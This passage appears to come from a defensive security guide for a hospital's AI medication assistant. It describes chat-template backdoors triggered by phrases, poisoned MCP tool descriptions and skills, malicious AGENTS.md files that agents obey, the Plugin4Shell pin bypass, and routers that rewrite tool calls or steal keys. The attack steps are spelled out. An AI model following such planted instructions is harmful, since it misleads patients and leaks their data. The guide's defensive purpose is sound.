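- if it is absent, T′(m) = T(m), character for character.

The attacker never has to contact the system again, because ordinary users supply the trigger. Fogel and colleagues chose polite phrases that people naturally add to a question. An attacker targeting a hospital might use the name of a common drug.

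The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: original or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. When the question contained the phrase, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. That small change probably comes from the extra phrase in the question, since the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original when the phrase is absent.

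The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as 1881 instead of 1884 for the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. Larger models were often worse affected. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 97.2% correct to 0.2%, while Qwen3 with 4 billion still got 67.6% right. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, though they say they have shown only a correlation. These models are well behind today's best, but newer models aren't necessarily safer, because the attack relies on a model following its system prompt, and a hospital wants a newer model to do that more reliably.

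No number of test questions without the trigger can distinguish the two templates. The paired test from the previous section would pass, and months of use by patients who never typed the phrase would reveal no difference.

Defences against prompt injection mostly fail here too, because they check messages and documents for suspicious content, while the altered template puts its instruction directly into the system section. In Fogel and colleagues' trials with AI agents, marking outside content with delimiters had no measurable effect. The most effective of the other defences cut the attack's success on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Changing the serving software did not help either, because the altered templates produced similar results in four widely used programs.

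Hugging Face's automatic scans didn't catch the altered files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several, saved a screenshot showing that one had completed its scan without warnings, then removed them all. The scans look for malware, unsafe ways of loading data and similar faults, and a template containing only ordinary conditions has none of these. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, answered that users are responsible for the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

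Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached much the same result in a parallel study, *BadTemplate*. They hid instructions in templates that made models misclassify any sentence containing a trigger. They tested the attack on six open and three closed models with five datasets, and it succeeded up to 100% of the time. Hidden instructions worked better in the system section than in the user's message. Hugging Face's checks missed these templates too, and a language model the researchers used to inspect templates found only a small fraction of them.

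Both groups carried out the attack themselves, so their results show that it works but not how many altered templates are in circulation. The frequency matters less than usual for a hospital, because the check that catches a changed template takes an engineer very little time.

### A change procedure for prompts and templates

The hospital should start by putting everything that shapes the prompt into version control, a system such as Git that records each change with its author and date. That includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, the chat template, any code that chooses between pieces of text, and old instructions that the code could still load. xAI's July failure is a good reason to delete the old instructions from the running system instead of leaving them unused, and the version history will keep a copy.

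A second person then approves each change before it goes live. This requirement has to be enforced technically, because xAI had roughly the alternative in May 2025, a rule that staff could bypass. The live system should accept only the approved version of the prompt, installed by a program, and no individual should be able to edit the live text directly. For emergencies, the hospital can let one person on duty restore the previous approved version or switch the assistant off, since neither action introduces new text.

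For a clinical assistant, the second person reviewing a prompt change should be able to judge the content. A pharmacist might approve the wording and an engineer the code around it. They need to see the edited lines and the finished prompts for several sample patients. Grok's published prompt, for example, includes or omits passages depending on settings, so a reviewer can't tell from the file alone what the model will read in a given case.

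Reading the prompt is not enough to predict its effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. In 2024, a line meant to make Google Gemini's pictures of people more diverse led it to draw Black and brown Nazi soldiers. Each approved change should therefore trigger a rerun of the end-to-end test.

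If the hospital hosts an open-weight model, the next control is to compare the downloaded template with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two files, compares their hashes and, if they differ, displays the differences line by line. It also returns an error code, so an automated release can stop at a mismatch. The reference copy should come from the developer's own repository, since a second volunteer's upload may contain the same fault. (Signed model files would help establish that the reference itself is genuine.)

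Fogel and colleagues doubt that this comparison would work across a whole platform, because many organisations edit templates for good reasons and every edit would raise an alarm. It is much easier for a single hospital, which runs only a handful of models, so somebody can explain every differing line or reject the file. They also describe scanners that search for the typical structure of a backdoor. An attacker can disguise that structure, but the disguised code still appears as an unexplained addition when an engineer compares the two templates.

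The hospital can also load its reviewed copy of the template from a separate file, so any code a stranger put in the bundled template never runs. A common serving program has an option for this, which Fogel and colleagues used in their experiments.

The running version may differ from the approved one, so the service should hash its prompt files and template when it starts. If any hash differs from the approved value, or the service can't obtain that value, it should not start. People who edit prompts must not have write access to the list of approved hashes, because they could then change a prompt and its hash together. A startup check misses later changes, so a service that can load a new prompt while running has to repeat the check each time it does.

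The last control is a log of the final text the model reads. For a self-hosted model, the hospital has to record this text after the chat template is applied, because a log of the conversation before that step would look clean during a template attack. The hospital can also have a separate program build the same prompt with the approved template and compare the two. The first triggered request would then produce a mismatch, and the service could block it before the model answers. This comparison is the only control in the procedure that could catch a trigger nobody knew about in a template that had passed the earlier checks. It works only if the separate program has a trustworthy copy of the template.

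With a closed model, the log can record only what the hospital sent. Text the provider adds will be missing, so the contract should require the provider to disclose it, or at least to announce changes to it. With any model, the log contains patients' questions and records, so it needs the same access rules as the medical record and a deletion date.

### Changes made in the patient's browser

None of these controls covers what happens before the message reaches the hospital. If a browser extension adds text to the patient's question, encryption doesn't help, because the extension changes the message before the browser encrypts it. The request arrives from her device with her valid login, and the server has no direct way to tell which words she typed. Lee and colleagues used this method in their thalidomide test on flagship models.

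The hospital has some control over scripts that the page itself loads. A content security policy, which the server sends with the page, limits where the browser may load scripts from. The page can also include a hash for each outside script, and the browser refuses any copy that doesn't match. This doesn't work for an analytics company that changes its script every week, which is a good reason to keep such scripts off the assistant's pages. These measures aren't designed to restrict an extension that the patient has installed and trusted.

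On staff computers, the hospital can allow only approved extensions. It can't do this for patients, but it can offer them a phone app, where browser extensions don't run. It can also limit the effects of an altered message. The server should take the drug list from the record after the message arrives, so that nothing in the browser can delete warfarin from it. The clinician who approves a refill should see the patient's message exactly as the server received it, because a paragraph of instructions to an AI system would look very odd to them.

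The chat template can help here. Fogel and colleagues wrote hardened templates that strip role markers from the user's message and label the rest as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised the models' average refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5%, and the models refused none of the harmless questions. The test used people's attempts to misuse a chatbot, so it is only indirectly relevant to text hidden in an innocent patient's message. It also covered just one model per family. The measure is still worth adopting because it takes little effort.

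An extension can also rewrite the answer on the screen, after every check on the server has passed. For the few answers where an error could kill, the hospital can send a copy by a separate route, such as a message from the pharmacy to the patient's phone. The hospital's own testers probably use clean browsers, so their end-to-end tests will miss anything that exists only on patients' machines.

Programs that staff install themselves deserve similar caution, even when they come from a well-known company. In July 2026, users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload the entire directory they ran it in. According to Willison, one person reported that it had uploaded their passwords, private keys and documents. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's source code. An employee who runs such a tool in a folder of patient records may disclose those records along with the question they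 type.

### Whether to publish the system prompt

The argument for publishing system prompts is that outsiders can spot a bad instruction that insiders missed or wanted. In February 2025, three months before the South Africa episode, Grok's prompt included an instruction, added by an xAI employee, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let users review its prompts, and it removed the instruction after several users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Users might have taken much longer to infer the instruction from Grok's answers alone. The AI Futures Project wants governments to consider making publication mandatory because it sees the prompt as the easiest place to bias a model.

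Companies have reasons not to publish their system prompts. A prompt may contain work they don't want competitors to copy, and an attacker who knows the exact wording can look for gaps in it. Some instructions may also be dangerous to reveal, such as a list of weapons techniques that the model must not discuss. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies could redact such passages if they explain why and let independent experts check them.

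Keeping a system prompt secret offers less protection than it appears to, because models often reveal their prompts. Willison obtained the prompt behind ChatGPT's study mode by asking for it in several ways and getting the same text each time. A hospital should therefore write its system prompt as though attackers have already read it. The prompt shouldn't contain passwords or any dose limit that the pharmacy system doesn't also enforce.

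In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not for their frontier systems. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on the model, which goes to the EU's AI Office but not automatically to the public.

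Publishing the system prompt seems the better choice for a hospital. Its instructions to a medication assistant contain little worth stealing, and patients, pharmacists and researchers could find mistakes in them. If any supplier refused to show the text even to an auditor, that would be a bad sign.

Publishing a prompt still doesn't prove that it is the one in use. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to its API, and they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. The AI Futures Project expects company law and whistleblower protections to deter outright lies about prompts. That may be right, but a published prompt can also be wrong by mistake. Willison blamed the gap in xAI's published prompts on its manual process for updating them, and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

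A hospital can make publication part of its change procedure by having the program that installs an approved prompt also publish the same file. An auditor can then check, for a sample of days, that the hospital's part of the logged text matches what was public that day.

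## Approving and isolating plugins

The change procedure for prompts covers the tool descriptions that the model reads. But when a tool comes in a plugin, an outside publisher writes its description and may be able to change it at any time. The plugin also brings code that the hospital didn't write. Approving a plugin means reviewing both its text and its code, then checking that neither changes afterwards.

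### How a plugin acts through code and text

Many plugins contain an MCP server, a program that provides tools to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server may run on the hospital's own machine (a local server) or on its publisher's machine (a remote server). A plugin may also contain skills, which are written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers in one plugin, so a single installation can add several programs and many pages of instructions.

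Code in a local plugin normally has all the rights of the account that runs it, as do the packages behind the wrapper. Red Hat (2026) warns about this in its guidance on plugins for Claude Code, an AI coding agent that edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. None of a plugin's components runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. A skill can also invoke a command, which calls a script that connects to an MCP server, even though the user approved only the installation.

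A plugin's text reaches the model by two routes. The orchestration code requests a list of tools from each MCP server and puts their names, descriptions and expected inputs into the model's input, where they help the model decide what to call. After a call, the tool's result goes into the input too.

Tool results can carry prompt injection even if the plugin's publisher is honest. The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let outside text, fetched through an MCP server, make the editor's agent run an attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Cursor fixed that flaw in July 2025, but the method still works elsewhere. According to Forkast, Tenet Security tried in June 2026 to hijack coding agents through connected services such as Sentry, which collects error reports from running software, and succeeded 85% of the time.

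Whether a plugin is dangerous also depends on what else the model can use. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) illustrates this with Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A model with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. The hospital assistant already has the first two, because it reads charts and letters from other institutions. A plugin that looks up drug prices on outside websites might seem harmless by itself, but it would give the assistant a way to send data out.

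### Poisoned descriptions, updates, skills and instruction files

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a tool's description could be used for an attack. Its sample tool added two numbers, but the description also included instructions for the model to read a private key from the user's computer, pass it to the tool in an extra input field and hide this from the user. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call but did not show everything it would send. Invariant Labs also showed that one tool's description could change how the model used a different, trusted tool. In the hospital, the description of a plugin that only looks up clinic opening hours could therefore include an instruction about how to complete refill drafts, and the model might follow it without ever calling the plugin.

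The postmark-mcp package let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It was available on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked as advertised, but that version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the package's developer. Postmark said it had not made the package and that someone had used its name.

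A review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong. Comparing tool descriptions later would not have exposed the change, because the harmful line was in the code. The emails arrived normally, so an end-to-end test that checked only what the recipient received would have passed. The hospital could have detected the copies by recording the plugin's outgoing traffic, or prevented them by pinning the version it had reviewed.

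Attackers have since used the same delay on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity Labs found in August 2026 on skills.sh, a public registry for skills. The attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and waited until the copies had collected downloads. They then added instructions that made agents gather passwords and access keys and send them out. One family of these skills was installed over 1.7 million times, but that isn't a count of individual users, and Zenity Labs could not say how many people lost data. Vercel, which runs the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity Labs had identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand.

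Attackers can also take over a skill that people already use, instead of publishing a lookalike. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, outsiders took over the repositories behind 925 such skills, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in large numbers. Still, a hospital that checks the publisher carefully at installation but never again would miss a later takeover.

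The fourth case began with an instruction file rather than an installation. Coding agents automatically read such files, including ones named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they work. In October 2026, Forever Security described finding one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises the case. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but instructed OpenAI's Codex to change its machine-wide settings, register an MCP server of the attacker's choosing and install a malicious package. Forever Security's product blocked the package.

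When the researchers reproduced the attack in isolation, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, and about half the time Claude Code followed it, changing its settings and sending its connection to the researchers' server. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. The researchers didn't know how the original file had arrived, but they noted that a website can place a file in Downloads without the user clicking anything.

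Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents are designed to obey these files. That leaves the deployer to stop a text file from adding a plugin that nobody approved. The hospital can run its agents in folders where only administrators can write, and keep the list of permitted plugins in settings that the agent cannot change.

### Plugin4Shell: pins that agents did not check

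Pinning is the usual protection against a plugin that changes after review. Git stores each snapshot of a project as a commit with its own 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can list the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent should then install only that commit.

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but did not check what they had received. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the sequence:

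1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash of the approved commit.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, a named pointer to a commit, and gives it that hash as its name. They point the branch at different code and make it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

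Gemini CLI had a variant of the fault. It fetched the right commit, but a branch with a different special name could take that commit's place in the next step. In every case the attacker had to control the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account. The victim only needed to have the plugin installed.

The repair is a single comparison. After fetching the code, the agent works out which commit is actually on the disk and stops if it differs from the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

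| Product | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public change log lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No entry in the change log describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it describes as unaffected, so outside support for its account matters, and the best public support is OpenAI's change log. A hospital that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have found nothing about security in Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179. As of September 18, no vendor had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE number (the standard public identifier for a vulnerability), so a scanner that searches for those numbers would not have flagged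 the old versions.

Developers who still use Copilot can limit the danger by installing plugins only from repositories hosted on GitHub. According to AIR, GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, which blocks this version of the attack but not the one that affects Gemini CLI.

These agents could affect the patient portal without being in it, because the hospital's developers may use them to write its code. The hospital's own installation scripts could contain the same mistake. An engineer can test for this by changing one harmless character in a copy of an approved plugin and giving the installer that copy with the old hash. If the installation succeeds, the pin provides no protection.

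### What the MCP specification requires

The current MCP specification dates from July 28, 2026, and its maintainers were still organising the next release cycle in November (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The specification separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), which an implementer can skip with a good reason. The rules that matter most for approving a plugin are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Security Best Practices*. In these rules, the client is the software that connects to the MCP server. In the hospital, the client is part of the orchestration code.

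| Matter | Required | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a local server | With one-click setup, the client shows the exact command and asks for approval | The client runs the server in a sandbox with minimal permissions |
| Tool calls | The server validates inputs, limits the rate of calls and controls access | A person can refuse any call; the client shows its inputs first |
| Tool results | The server sanitises its output and follows its output format, if it has declared one | The client checks results before the model reads them |
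| Labels such as "read-only" | The client distrusts them unless it trusts the server | |
| Changes to the tool list | The list does not vary from one connection to another | The server notifies clients that have subscribed to changes |
| Credentials | The server rejects access tokens issued for other services | |

The last column lists the most useful protections against a hostile plugin. Many of the requirements in the middle column apply to the server itself, so a malicious server can ignore them. It can also label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The maintainers acknowledge this on the Model Context Protocol blog and advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing.

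The rules for tools don't require a client to record the hash of a description or ask for new approval when it changes. A server may change its tool list over time, and a hostile one has no reason to send the recommended notice of the change. *Why MCP security is different* points out that a remote server's operator can switch descriptions at will or on a timer, while a local server usually changes only when the user installs an update. Users can then check what changed, but few do.

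The July revision makes such checks easier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and a rule that tool lists no longer vary by connection. A client that uses the same credential should therefore get the same list each time until the publisher changes it, so any unexplained difference deserves investigation. The revision also tightened the rules on logins. Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) describes one that ties a client's credentials to the service that issued them.

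Now that sessions have been removed, a server that has to remember something between calls gives the client an identifier, such as a draft number, and the model passes it back later. The specification forbids servers from treating possession of that identifier as proof of identity. Akamai warns that poorly secured state such as this could expose customer data. In the hospital, a refill plugin that accepted any draft number would let one patient open another patient's draft.

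### A procedure for approving plugins

Few of the controls that experts recommend have strong evidence behind them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those links had been directly assessed. A hospital therefore has to choose its controls largely by asking which would have stopped a known attack.

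The easiest control is to do without the plugin. The person who wants it should write down the task it will perform and why existing software can't do it. If the plugin only passes requests to a system the hospital already runs, a developer may be able to write a replacement in an afternoon, which would give the hospital control of both the code and the description. Reviewing the written request can also help the hospital notice that a new plugin would complete the lethal trifecta.

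The reviewer should next check the publisher by following the link to the package from the supplier's own website, instead of searching a marketplace for a familiar name. Someone who did this for Postmark would have had no reason to reach postmark-mcp. Download counts are weak evidence, since AIR built a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Even a verified account does not guarantee that a package is safe, as happened in October 2026 when a tampered Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's name in Cursor's marketplace.

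The reviewer then lists the permissions the task needs, starting from none. The list should cover data, actions, files and network addresses, because a plugin with modest access to records can still do a lot of damage if it can contact any server on the internet. The publisher's list of requested permissions is open to negotiation.

An engineer reads the code, including any script that runs during installation. Someone who knows the clinical task uses an editor that displays invisible characters to read all the text the plugin can put into the model's input, including the names of input fields. Reasons to reject the plugin include a mention of another company's tool, an instruction not to inform the user, and a free-text field with no clear purpose. The attack by Invariant Labs used such a field to carry the stolen key. Automated scanners can help with this reading but can't replace it.

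After approval, the hospital stores its own copy of the plugin and records a hash of the contents. The startup check for prompts and templates should cover these files too, with the hash calculated from what is on the disk. Automatic updates have to be off, so somebody has to watch for new versions and review them promptly so that the hospital still gets security fixes.

Each plugin should run in a separate process under its own account, with its own credentials. A compromised plugin then cannot read another plugin's secrets or use the application server's access, and the hospital can revoke one plugin's credentials without shutting down the rest. Process isolation does not stop a malicious tool description from influencing how the model uses other tools, because the model reads the descriptions of all available tools together. The hospital can reduce that risk by offering the model only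 the tools that the current conversation needs. It can also write its own descriptions, so the publisher's wording never reaches the model.

The last step repeats for as long as the plugin is in use. Whenever the orchestration code fetches a tool list, it should sort the list, hash it and compare the result with the approved value. If the values differ, the affected tool should fail closed, so the system refuses to use it until a reviewer has approved the change. Some changes will only be corrected spelling mistakes, and patients will still lose a feature for an hour or a day. That is acceptable for a refill assistant because patients can still telephone the pharmacy. A remote plugin's code can change while its description stays the same, so a local plugin is usually the better choice for sensitive work.

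The approved list has to be enforceable. GitHub Copilot administrators, for example, can restrict installation to managed marketplaces, block particular plugins and approve MCP servers by address, command or name. Approving servers by name is the weakest of these three methods because two servers can use the same name, a risk noted in the MCP specification.

### Approving the refill plugin

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's pharmacy system offers its refill tool as a local MCP server. The need is clear, because the assistant can't draft refills without some connection to that system. The hospital already has a contract with the vendor and downloads the package from the vendor's customer site. It grants two of the nine permissions the vendor requests.

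| Requested permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's active prescriptions | Grant, for the logged-in patient only | The tool has to find the warfarin prescription |
| Create a refill draft | Grant | This is the task |
| Read the rest of the chart | Refuse | A refill draft doesn't need clinic notes |
| Change the dose of a prescription | Refuse | A clinician does this in the pharmacy system |
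| Send the refill for dispensing | Refuse | A clinician has to approve the draft first |
| Send email to patients | Refuse | The portal already notifies them, and email could carry data out |
| Send usage statistics to the vendor | Refuse | The plugin needs to contact only the pharmacy system |
| Read and write the server's files | Refuse | The plugin runs in its own container with its own storage |
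| Update itself | Refuse | New code would run without review |

The pharmacy system has to issue the plugin a credential that cannot perform the refused actions, because a written refusal alone does not block them. A tester should then use that credential to try to change an invented patient's dose and confirm that the attempt fails. The tester should check the network rules in a similar way, by trying to reach an outside address from the plugin's container.

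Restricting the tool to the logged-in patient takes some care. *Why MCP security is different* notes that the protocol does not by itself show a server which user started a request. The application server checked the patient's login, so it should supply her identity through a channel that the model can't write to. If the model filled in the patient number, a sentence hidden in an imported letter might cause it to use another patient's.

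The pharmacist who reads the tool's description finds an input field called "notes" and a suggestion that the model put relevant history there. The field is probably meant as a convenience, but it would move text from the chart into the plugin, which the hospital has just decided not to allow. The hospital asks the vendor to remove the field and, until then, rejects any call that fills it in. It also writes its own two-sentence description for the model to read. When the tool returns a result, the orchestration code passes on only a draft number and a status from a fixed list, so the plugin can't send the model instructions in free text.

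Another change worth requesting from the vendor is to make the tool accept only a prescription number. It currently accepts a dose, although a refill should repeat the existing prescription. With the change, the pharmacy system could copy the 2.5 mg from its own record, and neither the model nor a router could turn it into 5 mg. Until then, the hospital has to check the dose before it executes the call.

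Six months later, the vendor releases a version whose tool can also suggest dose adjustments based on recent blood tests. The installer blocks the new package because its hash doesn't match, and the old version keeps running. The reviewers find that the update needs access to laboratory results and would let the assistant advise on doses, which its system prompt forbids. They reject it and ask the vendor for separate security fixes for the old version.

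## Choosing and running the routers that carry model traffic

Even a plugin with tightly restricted permissions acts on the tool calls it receives, and in the hospital example every tool call passes through the router. The hospital could instead buy access directly from model providers, so it has to decide whether it needs a router and, if so, who should run it.

### What a router offers and what it concentrates

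Suppose three hospital departments each run an application that uses models from three providers. Without a router, the hospital may have to manage nine provider keys, with separate bills and logs. A router keeps the provider keys in one place and issues each application a single key. The IT department can then cut off one application without disturbing the others, cap its spending, and find every request in one log.

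Routers also help when something fails. Xie and colleagues describe how routers spread requests over a pool of accounts, keep each account within its rate limit and avoid accounts that have stopped working. Businesses run the open-source router LiteLLM partly to avoid depending on one supplier, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that by mid-2026 LiteLLM's container image had over 240 million downloads and OpenRouter offered more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

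The same arrangement also makes a router risky. An attacker who steals one of the nine keys gets one application's access to one provider, but one who takes over the router gets all the provider keys and can read and rewrite every department's traffic. Automatic failover can also switch patients to a different model without further approval, perhaps one that the hospital's paired test never covered. If the router goes down, every application behind it stops.

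A hospital with one assistant and one provider gains little from a router, because its application server can hold the API key and log the traffic.

### The test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, sets out how they tested each router:

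1. They registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router on tasks that needed shell commands, package installations and changes to files.
3. They executed every returned tool call in a sandbox and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

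The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. To detect theft, they exposed their own monitored Amazon cloud access keys to the routers and counted a theft only when someone later used one.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
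| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The paid routers don't look safer or more dangerous in this data. One case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The 17 thefts are a minimum, because a router that copied a key without using it would have left no sign. A hospital can use the same method by giving its invented test patient an email address used nowhere else and watching for messages to it, though receiving none is only weak reassurance.

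Both routers with triggers would have passed a short test. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when an agent was executing tool calls without human approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. The hospital can catch a router that simply waits for a set number of requests by running its paired test through the same account and key as its real patient traffic, and by continuing the test for as long as it uses the router. But it can't test for every condition an attacker might choose.

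An honest router may also pass traffic to someone else's compromised router, and the researchers ran two further studies of how this happens. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments by which providers measure and bill text) through the key, which exposed more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex to the researchers. They could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays had reused the key.

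The second study used decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 other addresses. They drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, then began to receive traffic from working relay services. About 2 billion tokens passed through them, along with 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was executing tool calls without human approval, so one rewritten command would have been enough to take control. The people running the sessions could not tell that their traffic had reached a decoy.

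These numbers come from a cheap and largely anonymous market. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates account for most of the free routers, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The figure of 9 in 428 is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a cloud company's router will rewrite a prescription. Any figure that a supplier quotes from the study is also worth checking. Crosley, for example, wrote the first version of his post from the abstract and later corrected its claim that 17 of the 28 paid routers had touched planted credentials.

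### Twenty relays, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested a more conventional part of the market. Their non-random sample consisted of 20 relays with English websites, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and ten charged the same or more.

The researchers assembled questions that the two models usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often missed. They sent each relay 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the results with the official API's. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. This difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Through the worst relay, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% through the official API.

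A low score does not prove that a relay swapped the model, because added instructions, different settings or extra refusals can also lower it. One relay's gap disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals. A normal score is also only weak evidence that a relay did not swap the model. When the researchers simulated replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the change only 4% of the time. When they replaced half, the detection rate was 78%.

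The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven changed status. Five no longer differed noticeably from the official service, and two newly did. Several of these changes were small movements around the threshold, and the researchers didn't measure how often the official service would change status when tested against itself. The change was harder to dismiss for one relay, which charged the official price and matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell 25 percentage points behind in the second. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet and sometimes answered correctly. This would fit a relay that had begun sending some of its traffic to an older model. A hospital that tests a relay only once, before signing the contract, could miss a change in the service its patients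 get two weeks later.

In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. One relay accounted for 24 of the 30 calls. The official API never returned forbidden tool calls. The calls named a dummy tool, nobody executed them, and none appeared in the second round. The relay, the model behind it, or a faulty conversion between formats could have caused them.

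Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 and three relays reported more than 4,400. A constant surplus would fit a hidden system prompt, though a relay could also be inflating its count. At the one relay where the researchers could check both the surplus and the account balance, customers paid for the extra tokens. At that relay's price for cached text, about 4,200 of them cost less than a tenth of a cent. That amount hardly matters to a hospital, but the extra tokens may be text that no pharmacist has approved. Comparing the token counts of the reference and portal runs is an easy way to look for such text, but matching counts don't prove that a relay added nothing, because a dishonest relay can report any number.

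Relays can also interrupt a service that patients rely on. One relay disabled three of the researchers' keys, each after the model refused a question on safety grounds. If a hospital's patients shared one key, a single patient's question about an overdose could cut off everyone else. Another relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests in the second round, compared with one refusal through the official API.

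Finally, the researchers asked for help with programming and software installation, and screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They reviewed every suspicious case by hand and confirmed none of them as injected code.

### Nine injecting routers in one study and none in the other

These results would be compatible even if both groups had sampled the same market. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, the chance that 20 randomly chosen routers include none that do is (1 − 9/428)²⁰, or about 65%. The 3,332 responses barely change this estimate, because they came from only 20 services.

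The two tests also gave a dishonest operator different opportunities. Liu and colleagues ran a working agent that executed commands and had credentials in its traffic, whereas Wu and colleagues sent isolated requests, executed nothing and planted no credentials. A router that misbehaved only when it saw an unsupervised agent working on a Go project would have behaved normally during Wu and colleagues' test, and they warn against combining the two rates. They also didn't look for stolen keys or stored conversations, so their study provides no evidence about the 17 thefts.

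The sellers may also have differed. A business that publishes prices and accepts credit cards probably has more to lose from sabotaging its customers than an anonymous operator on a forum, though neither study tested that explanation. The more conventional sellers look less likely to attack a hospital outright, although the evidence for this is rather thin. They also look quite likely to deliver something other than what the hospital ordered.

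### What coding agents do with a rewritten tool call

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested in July 2026 whether coding agents would stop a hostile router. Its researchers built a router that replayed recorded model responses from three programming tasks and inserted one of 400 malicious tool calls into each run. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the open-source agent OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls.

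Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode should only read files, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the inserted tool call did not come from the model. Built-in automatic reviewers also failed because their requests went through the same router. The study did not test the mode in which a person approves each command, so it doesn't show whether human approval works.

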